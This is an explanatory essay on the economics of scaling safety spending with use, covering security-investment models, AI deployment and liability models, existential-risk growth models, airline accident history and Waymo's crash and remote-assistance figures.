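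Suppose a service has a shared safeguard with β = 1, spends $10 million a year on it, and causes $10 million of harm. After growing tenfold, the service could pursue any of three aims.

| Aim | Spending | Remaining harm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |
| Lowest sum | $32 million | $32 million | $63 million |
| Constant total | $100 million | $10 million | $110 million |

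Under the constant-rate standard, the developer stops spending when another $1 would still prevent $10 of harm, while under the constant-total standard it pays $10 to prevent the last $1 of harm. Small errors in the amount spent matter much less than choosing the wrong standard. When β = 1, spending half or twice the best amount raises the sum of spending and remaining harm by only a quarter.

Spending and harm both grow faster if attackers' attempts grow faster than use. If attempts grow as N^a, the exponent for both becomes (a + γβ)/(1 + β). With a = 1.6 and β = 1, a tenfold increase in use multiplies both by 6.3 for a shared safeguard (γ = 0) and by 20 for one that each use needs separately (γ = 1). In the second case, harm per use doubles even if the developer spends exactly the right amount.

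The rule requires someone to put a price on harm, which is easier for a stolen payment than for a suicide. It also treats all harm as something society could, in principle, pay for, so it is a poor guide to a catastrophe that would destroy society.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known version of the rule comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Without extra spending, a breach has probability v and would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. They considered two curves for the probability of a breach after the company spends S:

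v / (1 + cS)^β

and

v^(1 + cS)

Here c measures how productive the spending is. The first curve is a power law, adjusted so that the probability equals v when spending is zero. The second is an exponential, so each additional dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, as independent layers of protection do.

For both curves, the best level of spending is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. If a company expects to lose $10 million without protection, it should spend at most $3.7 million, however effective the protection is.

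That is an upper limit, and a growing service may fall well below it. In the next table, v is 50%, β is 1 for the power law, and the first $1 million halves the chance of a breach on both curves. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Expected loss without protection | Power law: spending | Power law: remaining loss | Exponential: spending | Exponential: remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
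| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 100 | 12.8 | 1.4 |

When the expected loss is $1 million, no protection is worth buying. At $4 million, the company should spend 25% of the expected loss under the power law and 37% under the exponential. At $10 billion, it should spend about 1% of the expected loss or less under either.

On the exponential curve, the remaining loss stays at $1.4 million however large the potential loss becomes, so a developer with independent layers that all uses share would hold total harm constant by minimizing costs. On the power law, the remaining loss grows roughly with the square root of the potential loss. These results apply to shared spending; if each use needs its own protection, the best share of the expected loss stays the same at any size.

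Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information isn't always worth spending the most on, because it can be extremely expensive to protect. With the exponential curve, the same c and $20 million at stake, the company should spend about $6 million if the chance of a breach is 90%, but nothing if it is 95%, because each dollar spent would then reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. For an AI agent that is very easy to hijack, this would be a reason to restrict its access to valuable accounts instead of adding more filters.

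### When the 37% limit fails

The limit holds as long as each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. It can fail when the last part of the spending removes the risk that is left. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed curves on which enough money removes the risk completely and the best level of spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. The original model doesn't allow spending to remove all the risk. But a modified version of these curves, which always leaves some risk, meets all the model's conditions and can also require spending almost 50%. If the curve doesn't have to be quite so smooth, the figure can approach 100%.

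For example, suppose a company could completely fix a flaw with an expected loss of $10 million by spending $9 million, and each dollar removes the same amount of risk. Each dollar then prevents about $1.11 of expected loss, so the company should spend the full $9 million. Replacing an insecure system might work this way if the company can move its data out a piece at a time.

The original model also assumes that enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as the company likes. This assumption fails if all of a developer's safeguards share a weakness. Willemson also sees no reason to expect either of the original curves to match a real system. The 37% figure is therefore useful for questioning a very large security budget, but it is not evidence that a small one is enough.

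### Choi's model of AI deployment

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends this approach to a company that decides how widely to use AI as well as how much to spend on defense. The probability of a breach is

α / (α + d)

where α is deployment and d is defense. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in. A breach costs λαθ, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is how severe breaches are for this company. Capability raises the loss because companies often give more capable systems broader access to data and more authority to act. The expected loss is the product of the two:

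λθα² / (α + d)

One more unit of defense prevents λθα² / (α + d)² units of loss. Setting this equal to one gives the best level of defense:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

If λθ is 1 or less, no defense is worthwhile. Above that, defense should grow in proportion to deployment, and the probability of a breach stays at 1/√(λθ) at any volume. The table shows the result for λθ = 4, in the model's abstract units.

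| Situation | Deployment | Defense | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Defense plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| After growth, lowest sum | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| After growth, same expected loss | 10 | 190 | 5% | 2 | 192 |

Holding the expected loss at 2 would take another 180 units of defense and prevent 18 units of loss. A company that bears only its own losses would never choose this.

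The figure of 190 also fits the earlier formula for the constant-total standard. The denominator α + d has to rise a hundredfold, from 2 to 200, and the formula gives the same hundredfold rise in spending when γ = 1 and β = 1.

Choi also considers companies whose exposure to attack grows faster than deployment, for instance because attackers can concentrate on one entry point while the company has to defend them all. Suppose exposure grows as the 1.2 power of deployment, so a tenfold rise in deployment raises exposure almost 16-fold. The best level of defense is then about 9.3 instead of 10, the chance of a breach rises from 50% to 63%, and the expected loss rises to 25. The company defends slightly less because each unit of defense now achieves less, and accepting more breaches is cheaper than preventing them.

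In this model, the company also chooses how much AI to deploy, and it doesn't always deploy more when the AI becomes more capable. In Choi's healthcare example, where breaches are especially costly, raising capability from 0.5 to 2 reduces the best level of deployment from 1.5 to 1.0. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real hospitals. The model covers a company's own losses from cyberattacks on the AI it uses, so it doesn't directly address fraud or dangerous advice that harms other people.

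### When the harm falls on other people

A developer that pays for all its safeguards but only some of the harm will spend too little. If it bears a share q of the harm, it will spend q^(1/(1 + β)) times as much as it would if it bore all the harm. In the example with $10 million of spending and $10 million of harm, a developer that bore only a quarter of the harm would spend $5 million and leave $20 million of harm. Its own costs would be $10 million, half what they would be if it bore all the harm, but the total cost to society would rise from $20 million to $25 million.

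If the developer's share of the harm stays the same, growth makes this loss larger in dollars but not as a percentage of the lowest sum. After tenfold growth, the developer would spend $16 million and leave $63 million of harm, whereas spending $32 million and leaving $32 million of harm would give the lowest sum. But the share may well fall. A company with $1 billion in assets can't pay for $5 billion of harm, so it has reason to treat that harm as if it were $1 billion. With β = 1, it would then spend about 45% of the right amount on preventing it.

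Choi finds that companies also deploy too much when outsiders bear part of the loss. In the financial services example, outsiders lose as much from a breach as the company does, and the company chooses a deployment level of 1.84. The best level for society is 0.53, with more than twice as much defense per unit of deployment. If a regulator can limit deployment but can't make the company improve its defenses, the best limit falls to 0.26, because each unit of deployment is then more dangerous.

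In Tsoy's model, a provider and its business customers can both pay for safety training. The provider invests first, then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses add any training of their own before competing for customers. The main result is that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, because it receives only part of the value its work creates for the businesses.

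The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, captures half of the gains in each negotiation, and, as in the earlier example, needs 100 times as much data to match a tenfold increase in a business's own data. If the businesses still do some training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. Safety isn't reduced in this case, because the businesses make up the difference, but doing so separately costs more in total. If they do no training of their own, the model is less safe when the provider does less work.

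Competition has the opposite effect on the businesses. A business with a safer model has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy finds that businesses therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Their investment grows as M^(1/(1 + β)), where M is the size of the market. This matches the result above for fully shared safeguards, because each business's training protects all its sales.

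These results concern ordinary errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. Including this harm in an extension of the model doesn't always raise the best level of safety investment. Safer AI lowers businesses' costs, so they sell more, which increases the number of errors that no training can remove. If most of the harm comes from those errors, less investment and less use can be better for consumers.

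### Liability, rate limits and caps

Total harm depends on how much care a developer takes with each use and on how many uses there are, and some legal rules control only the level of care. The economist Steven Shavell made this distinction in 1980 when he compared two liability rules for accidents. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was.

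If courts set the required level of care where the last dollar spent on safeguards prevents one dollar of harm, negligence and strict liability lead to the same care, but the amount of use can differ. Suppose these safeguards cost one cent per use and leave two cents of expected harm. A use worth 1.5 cents after all other costs goes ahead under negligence because the developer pays only for the safeguards. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for the harm, for a total of three cents, so the use doesn't happen. If 4 billion of a service's 10 billion uses were worth less than three cents, strict liability would reduce total expected harm from $200 million to $120 million without changing the safeguards.

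Strict liability works this way only if victims can identify who harmed them and get compensation. If one victim in five is compensated, the developer expects to pay 0.4 cents per use in damages. Even if it keeps the same safeguards, its total cost is 1.4 cents per use, and the 1.5-cent use goes ahead after all. Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile use when outsiders share the benefits, for example when a researcher uses AI to find a treatment that helps other people.

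Regulators can also limit harm directly, either per use or in total.

| Rule | Care with each use | Number of uses | Total harm as use grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Courts set the required level | No limit | Can rise |
| Strict liability | The developer chooses, and pays for the remaining harm | Uses worth less than their full cost stop | Can rise, at the developer's expense |
| Limit on harm per use | The developer must meet the limit | No limit | Can rise in proportion to use |
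| Cap on total harm | The developer must improve it as use grows | Growth must stop if care can't improve enough | Stays at or below the cap |

A fixed limit per use suits safeguards applied separately to each exchange, such as screening, because the failure rate that minimizes total cost doesn't change as deployment grows. For shared safeguards, such as safety training, that rate falls, so a fixed limit gradually becomes too lenient. With β = 1, a regulator minimizing total cost would have to lower the limit by 68% after tenfold growth.

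As the service grows, a cap on total harm can require the developer to spend many dollars to prevent one dollar of harm, or to turn away valuable uses. That may be acceptable for harms that people refuse to put a price on, but it is wasteful for minor ones. A cap is also hard to enforce when copies of a model fail together, because the harm has already happened by the time the regulator knows that the developer has exceeded the cap.

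Whether the law holds a model provider or its business customers responsible for harm may have little effect on safety investment. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider leaves this investment unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability encourages investment by making accidents more expensive, but also discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the harm. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety never lowers investment, though a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

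### Durable and repeated precautions

Law and economics also distinguishes durable precautions, which are taken once, from repeated ones, which are taken every time. Installing a guardrail on a bridge is a durable precaution, while checking the mirror before changing lanes is a repeated one. For an AI service, safety training and strict limits on what an agent can access last until the next model or redesign, while reviewing an agent's actions has to be repeated.

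Choi's model contains both kinds. Defense, d, includes monitoring and incident response, which the company pays for continually. The severity of a breach, λ, changes slowly and depends on how well the company has separated its data and restricted access. Suppose λθ is 4 and a redesign cuts λ by three-quarters, lowering λθ to 1, where no further defense is worthwhile. At a deployment level of 1, the combined cost of defense and expected loss falls from 3 to 1, saving 2 per period. At a level of 10, it falls from 30 to 10, saving 20. If the redesign costs 10 units per period, it is worthwhile only at deployment levels above 5. Growth therefore makes durable precautions more attractive, even when the best amount of monitoring per use stays the same.

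People also make mistakes with precautions they must repeat. A reviewer who handles 999 out of 1,000 cases properly will mishandle 1,000 in a million and 10,000 in ten million. Under negligence, a court that treats each lapse as careless can hold the developer liable for all the resulting harm, so the developer's liability grows with use, much as it would under strict liability. A court can usually judge a durable precaution, such as access limits, once for the whole service. If it finds the precaution adequate, the developer owes nothing for the harm that still occurs, however much the service is used.

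## Must a society's safety spending outgrow its use of risky technology?

Human extinction would be permanent, whereas a company can survive a breach and pay for the damage. The relevant risk is therefore the total chance of catastrophe over all future years, not the chance per use.

Economists call the chance of catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate. If it is δ₁ in the first year, δ₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving T years is approximately

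e^−(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. If it instead halves every century, the yearly hazards never add up to more than about 0.14, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 87%. The constant-total standard, which would keep the expected number of catastrophes per year constant, therefore isn't enough in the long run. For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard has to fall toward zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

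### The scale effect

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examined how economic growth affects this sum. In his model, people produce either consumption goods, which bring dangers with them, or safety goods, such as laboratory protection and locks on nuclear weapons. The hazard is

k × C^a / G^b

where C is total consumption, G is total safety goods and k is a constant. (The letters a and b have new meanings here.) Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because climate change depends on total emissions and nuclear winter on the total number of weapons.

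To keep the hazard constant, G^b must grow as fast as C^a, so

G must grow as C^(a/b)

Safety goods only have to keep pace with consumption if a equals b, but they have to outgrow it if a is larger. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, a tenfold rise in consumption requires 21.5 times the safety goods. If 5% of workers make safety goods at first, and productivity rises equally in both sectors, that share must reach about 10% after one tenfold rise in consumption, 20% after two and 34% after three.

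The difference a − b is the scale effect. If consumption and safety goods both grow tenfold, the hazard is multiplied by 10^(a − b), a 26% increase in this example. Aschenbrenner points out that earlier work, including that of the economists Martin and Pindyck, assumed that society could avert each possible catastrophe by giving up a constant share of consumption. That is true only if a and b are equal, so the earlier work assumed there was no scale effect.

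Better technology lets society produce more safety goods per person, but only up to a limit. In the model, discoveries come from scientists, so technology can keep improving in the long run only if the population grows. If nearly everyone works on safety, total safety goods grow as the population to the power 1 + R, where R measures how productive research is. If consumption per person stays level, total consumption grows in step with the population, and keeping the hazard constant requires safety goods to grow as the population to the power a/b. Society can't produce safety goods that fast if a/b is greater than 1 + R.

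| Exponents | Fixed share of people working on safety | Share that a planner adjusts over time |
|---|---|---|
| a less than b | Hazard falls toward zero | Hazard falls toward zero |
| a greater than b, but a/b less than 1 + R | Hazard keeps rising, and catastrophe is certain | Safety's share rises, and survival is possible |
| a/b greater than 1 + R | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

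In the middle row, survival also depends on how much people value extra consumption. Survival is possible only if well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. Otherwise, the planner keeps accepting some risk in return for more consumption, and the hazard never falls to zero. Most of the estimates Aschenbrenner cites, from asset prices and labor supply, are consistent with a ceiling.

### Why risk might rise and then fall

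In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a reason to expect societies to spend a larger share on safety as they grow richer. In their main model, technology improves at a steady rate, and a planner decides how much potential consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they could lose is worth more. The planner then gives up a growing share, and the hazard falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety". Economists have proposed a similar rise and fall for pollution.

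In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. They chose the inputs to produce the first two figures, so the survival figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. With the same inputs, safety is expensive in the long run. Each tenfold rise in what the economy could produce eventually raises consumption only about 2.5-fold, while the hazard falls by 37%.

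Faster growth can also reduce total risk by shortening the dangerous period. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in their December 2025 revision that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

This argument works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as those from nuclear arsenals. If the danger comes from developing new technologies, faster growth may raise or lower total risk. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing the same technologies faster doesn't change the total risk, although stopping development would.

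### Rivalry and unmeasured exponents

No single planner sets real policy by weighing costs and benefits for everyone. One participant in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. If so, greater wealth could pay for more weapons as well as more safety.

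Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their conclusions about policy assume that policy is optimal. They also give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. In it, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so the hazard at time t is proportional to the level of technology divided by t². If technology grows as t^0.5, the hazard falls as 1/t^1.5, the total hazard over time stays finite, and survival is possible. If technology grows as t^1.5, the hazard falls only as 1/t^0.5, the total grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain.

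They reply that slowing technology reduces total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of getting richer sooner. The argument holds for dangers from existing technologies, but it doesn't show that policy will be good enough. A race between countries or companies could be such a lasting failure.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner's original model. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he argued that the most worrying risks probably come from advances in technology, not from consumption. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

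Nobody has measured the exponents. Aschenbrenner argues that a is probably greater than b because technological risk seems to have risen over the past century even though safety's share of output has apparently risen too. But he found no good data on safety spending, and nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases. He cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for R, so catastrophe becomes unavoidable in his model once a/b exceeds a limit somewhere between 1.5 and 3. If the limit is 1.5, a = 0.75 and b = 0.45 would make catastrophe unavoidable. Aschenbrenner considers this "surprisingly possible", but concentrates on the cases where society's choices can still affect the outcome.

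### When rivals divide compute between safety and performance

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers competing to build an advanced AI system. Each developer divides the computing power it buys between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning, while a disaster harms everyone.

If X_p is the compute for performance and X_s is the compute for safety, performance grows as X_p^m, and the odds that a developer avoids a disaster grow as

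X_s^j / X_p^(θm)

The exponents j and m measure how productive compute is for safety and for performance, respectively. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. If a developer increases both kinds of compute tenfold, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 10^(j − θm). Safety therefore improves with scale if j is greater than θm and worsens if j is smaller.

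Suppose j and m are both 0.5, and the chance of avoiding a disaster starts at 90%, or odds of nine to one. With θ = 0.5, tenfold growth in both safety and performance compute raises the chance to 94%. With θ = 1.5, the same growth lowers it to about 83%, and keeping it at 90% would require 32 times as much safety compute instead of ten. As in Aschenbrenner's model, whether safety has to outgrow the activity depends on a ratio of exponents, here θm/j instead of a/b.

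Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical and pay the same price, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if safety improves with scale in this sense. Otherwise, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely, because performance outpaces safety. They computed this numerically for two competitors. They cite evidence that performance follows a power law, and more limited evidence that some safety measures do too, but they don't estimate θ.

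The result changes when developers face different prices. A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A large enough subsidy puts that developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster falls toward zero. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary, suggests that attaching conditions to subsidies, such as passing a safety audit, would probably be better.

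In a newer model, more resources can also either help or hurt. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other.

### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

A developer that wants more compute for safety research must take it either from serving customers or from research into more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options for a single regulated developer that reaches its most capable system in 18 months. The developer initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. A regulator minimizes the chance of losing control of the AI while limiting how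 much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

Moving compute from customers to safety reduces the service they get but doesn't delay new capabilities. In the baseline, taking the compute from capability research prevents 25% more of the hazard per unit moved than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the more dangerous models arrive. But it also delays the better models and the end of capability research, when its compute can serve customers.

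If customers can use more than about 63.5% of all compute once capability research ends, compute for safety should come from their current share. Taking it from capability research would delay the end of that research, and so delay the large increase in compute available to customers. Below that level, capability research should contribute too.

A larger customer base strengthens the case for taking the compute from customers, because losing one percentage point hurts them less when their share is already large. In Gan's formula, the loss is about 29% smaller when customers have 60% of compute than when they have 30%. A larger customer share also leaves less for research, so losing one point slows research more. With the other inputs unchanged, customers should provide the extra safety compute if capability research has less than 42% of the total, even if they can't use any of the compute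 that the safety work later frees. If capability research has more than 64%, it should provide the extra compute, regardless of how much of the freed compute customers could use.

Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more is above the 64% level, which suggests taking safety compute from capability research. But that remainder also includes free users, safety work and the company's internal use of its models, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

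In this model, safety spending also has to grow as fast as the developer's total compute. The speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount, so a developer whose compute doubles has to double its safety compute to keep learning about safety at the same speed.

In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the developer proceeds at full speed. Raising safety's share from 5% to about 15% by reducing customers' share lowers the chance to 58%, and concentrating the same reduction early lowers it to 51%. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the effectiveness of safety research to another of the group's judgments, so these percentages are assumptions and their consequences, not forecasts. If the starting figure is 25% instead, early safety spending lowers it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold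 doesn't change.

### From output and capability to the number of uses

Aschenbrenner measures scale by total consumption, his later paper with Trammell by the level of technology, and the AI models by compute or capability. None of these models measures scale by the number of uses, which can grow without any change in capability, as when twice as many people use the same chatbot.

Aschenbrenner's formula applies here if, with the safeguard held fixed, the hazard grows as N^a, where N is the number of uses. A fully shared safeguard then has to grow as N^(a/b) to keep the hazard constant, which matches the earlier result for a shared safeguard when attackers' attempts grow as N^a. If each use carries a small independent risk of catastrophe, a is 1. If the danger is that one laboratory builds a system it can't control, a may be close to 0, because the number of customers hardly affects that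 risk.

The formula also applies only when all uses share the same safety goods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that monitoring wastewater for new diseases can reduce the risk from any number of biological experiments, while every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. When each use needs its own protection, spending has to grow as N^(1 + a/b) instead.

Gan's model includes a risk that accumulates each month because an AI in use has repeated chances to do harm, but this risk doesn't rise with the number of customers. It makes up half of the total hazard in the baseline. If doubling use doubled this risk, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%, or from 25% to 35% in the lower-risk version. Taking compute from customers might then have the further benefit of reducing use, and with it the chances for harm.

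The argument that risk eventually falls carries over least well to AI deployment, because it depends on people getting richer. A service can grow tenfold by attracting ten times as many users, without any of them becoming richer or more willing to pay for safety. Its developer will have more revenue, but whether it spends it on safety depends on its competitors and on how much of the harm the service causes it has to pay for.

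## What happened to safety costs when other activities grew?

Airlines, driverless taxis, social networks and polluting industries all grew while people tried to limit the harm they caused. Their histories can show whether safety gets cheaper with size if volume, harm and spending were recorded at more than one date. Volume and harm are usually well documented, but spending on safety seldom is, partly because much of it also pays for something else, as when an airline overhauls an engine for both safety and reliability.

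### The forecast of an airline crash every week

Around 1990, Boeing projected that growing air traffic would lead to 20 to 25 fatal crashes a year by 2005 in which the aircraft was lost, up from about 13 a year in the 1980s, according to Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash*. Traffic was increasing, but the installation of cockpit warning systems and landing-guidance equipment was not. The Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* commented in 1991 that the industry could not survive such a record, even though the accident rate would still be falling. In 1997, the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash almost every week by 2015 unless the accident rate fell.

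The projection was reasonable. FlightGlobal's *Airline Safety & Losses* (2016) puts the rate at the start of the 1990s at one fatal accident per 600,000 or 700,000 flights. In 2025 there were 38.7 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. At the old rate, those flights would have had 55 to 65 fatal accidents, slightly more than one a week, but IATA counted eight. The two organizations may not count exactly the same kinds of flight, but that could hardly explain a sevenfold difference.

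The American commission wanted the rate of fatal aviation accidents to fall by 80% within ten years, but the worry behind this target was the total number of accidents. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, the US rate had leveled off in the early 1990s while flying was projected to double in 15 to 20 years, and the industry feared how the public would react to twice as many accidents. The government's audit office, GAO, warned that commercial aviation accidents could rise to nine a year by 2007.

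Traffic was projected to grow by 41% to 59% in ten years, so the constant-total standard required a cut in the accident rate of only 29% to 37%. The target of an 80% cut would have reduced the number of accidents by about 70%. *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (AviationPros, 2006) reported that in June 2006 the US aviation regulator thought the country was on pace to meet that target. The country missed it, with an actual fall over the decade of 65%, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). If that was the fall in the rate and traffic grew as projected, the number of accidents still fell by about half, which comfortably met the constant-total standard.

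Worldwide totals are now so low that a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The table compares IATA's figures with those in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

| Measure | Airlines' count, 2024 | Airlines' count, 2025 | UN agency's count, 2024 | UN agency's count, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
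| Accidents | 54 | 51 | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 7 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Deaths | 244 (on board) | 394 (on board) | 296 | 387 |

The two counts differ even on whether fatal accidents became more or less common. With an average of about six a year, chance alone typically moves the number by two or three. The number of deaths varies even more. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025 came from one crash in India. Five-year averages are more useful. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* reports IATA's figures as one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, which is a 38% fall in the rate.

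### Did size make flying safer?

Some aviation safety improvements protect every flight. Any airline can use what investigators learn about the cause of an accident, a better design for a warning system or a better training method. The warning system itself is a cost per aircraft, spread over thousands of flights, and landing guidance is a cost per runway. Pilots, maintenance and air traffic control cost money on every flight, or close to it. Aviation therefore has safeguards with crowding exponents near 0, near 1 and in between.

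We don't know how much all this cost. When the commission reported, GAO's *Aviation Safety and Security* noted that nobody had settled what the commission's recommendations would cost or who would pay for them. We can't calculate a cost elasticity for aviation because we lack consistent data on safety spending over time.

Accident figures give some indirect evidence. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* reports that, over two decades, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by more than 20%. Taking the rise as 20%, if growth alone had caused the improvement, each 1% of extra traffic would have cut the rate by about 5%, which is hard to believe. Most of the gain must have come from progress over time. But that progress was not automatic. FlightGlobal observed that the 1990s had more fatal accidents than the 1980s, despite an unprecedented amount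 of safety work.

AI developers can't count on a similar record. Mountains and weather don't adapt to a new warning system, so a solved problem tends to stay solved. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, which leaves plenty of time to apply the lessons of each failure, whereas OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra within about two months. An airliner also has only one job, while an AI model has many. Aviation's closest equivalent to AI misuse is terrorism. Terrorists do adapt, and airports rely heavily on screening every passenger against them, which adds a cost to every trip.

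### Waymo's miles and crashes

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. According to NHTSA (2025), the federal road safety regulator, its cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. By February 2026 they were driving more than four million a week. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

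| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's total | Expected total for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

Waymo did this analysis itself, using crashes it must report to NHTSA. It raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the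 rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in 2021–2024. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, adds that the human drivers in this comparison include those who behave very badly, and that many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professionals or careful drivers.

There is no sign yet that Waymo's injury crash rate falls as its service grows. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 220 million miles, and the figure was still 82% at 271 million. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 94% to 95%, but there were only about three such crashes in total, so one more or one fewer would change the figure by more than that. At a constant rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, doubling weekly mileage from two million to four million would raise injury crashes from 1.3 to 2.7 a week.

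Waymo argues that its service should be judged by crashes per mile, since more driving brings more collisions. This constant-rate standard is more persuasive for Waymo than for most uses of AI because its miles can replace more dangerous human driving. If every Waymo mile replaced a mile with a human driver, the service prevented about 841 injury crashes. If all its miles were additional, it was involved in 183 injury crashes that would not otherwise have happened. Total injury crashes fall as long as at least 18% of Waymo's miles replace average human driving. Nobody has a similar figure for how often a chatbot replaces something more dangerous.

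### How many cars can one remote assistant support?

In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can request advice from a human assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 of these assistants on duty in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes almost 300 people working 40-hour weeks. At 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of paid assistant time per ride.

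Remote assistance looks like a safeguard with a crowding exponent of 1, because an assistant who is advising one car can't advise another. But Waymo says requests for help have grown more slowly than mileage, which it attributed to better driving software in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The company would not disclose how often cars ask for help or its ratios of assistants to cars, which it considers trade secrets. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". Outsiders have a ratio for only one date, so they can't calculate how staffing responds to growth.

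Even with the full series, it would be hard to separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of technical progress, because each request can help improve the software. Motional, another driverless car company, told the senator that paths its assistants have reviewed can become training data for the whole fleet. A larger fleet produces more of this data.

Averages also don't show the need for spare capacity, because an assistant can support 43 cars only if they don't all need help at once. After a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 stalled Waymo cars, some of which were blocking emergency services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

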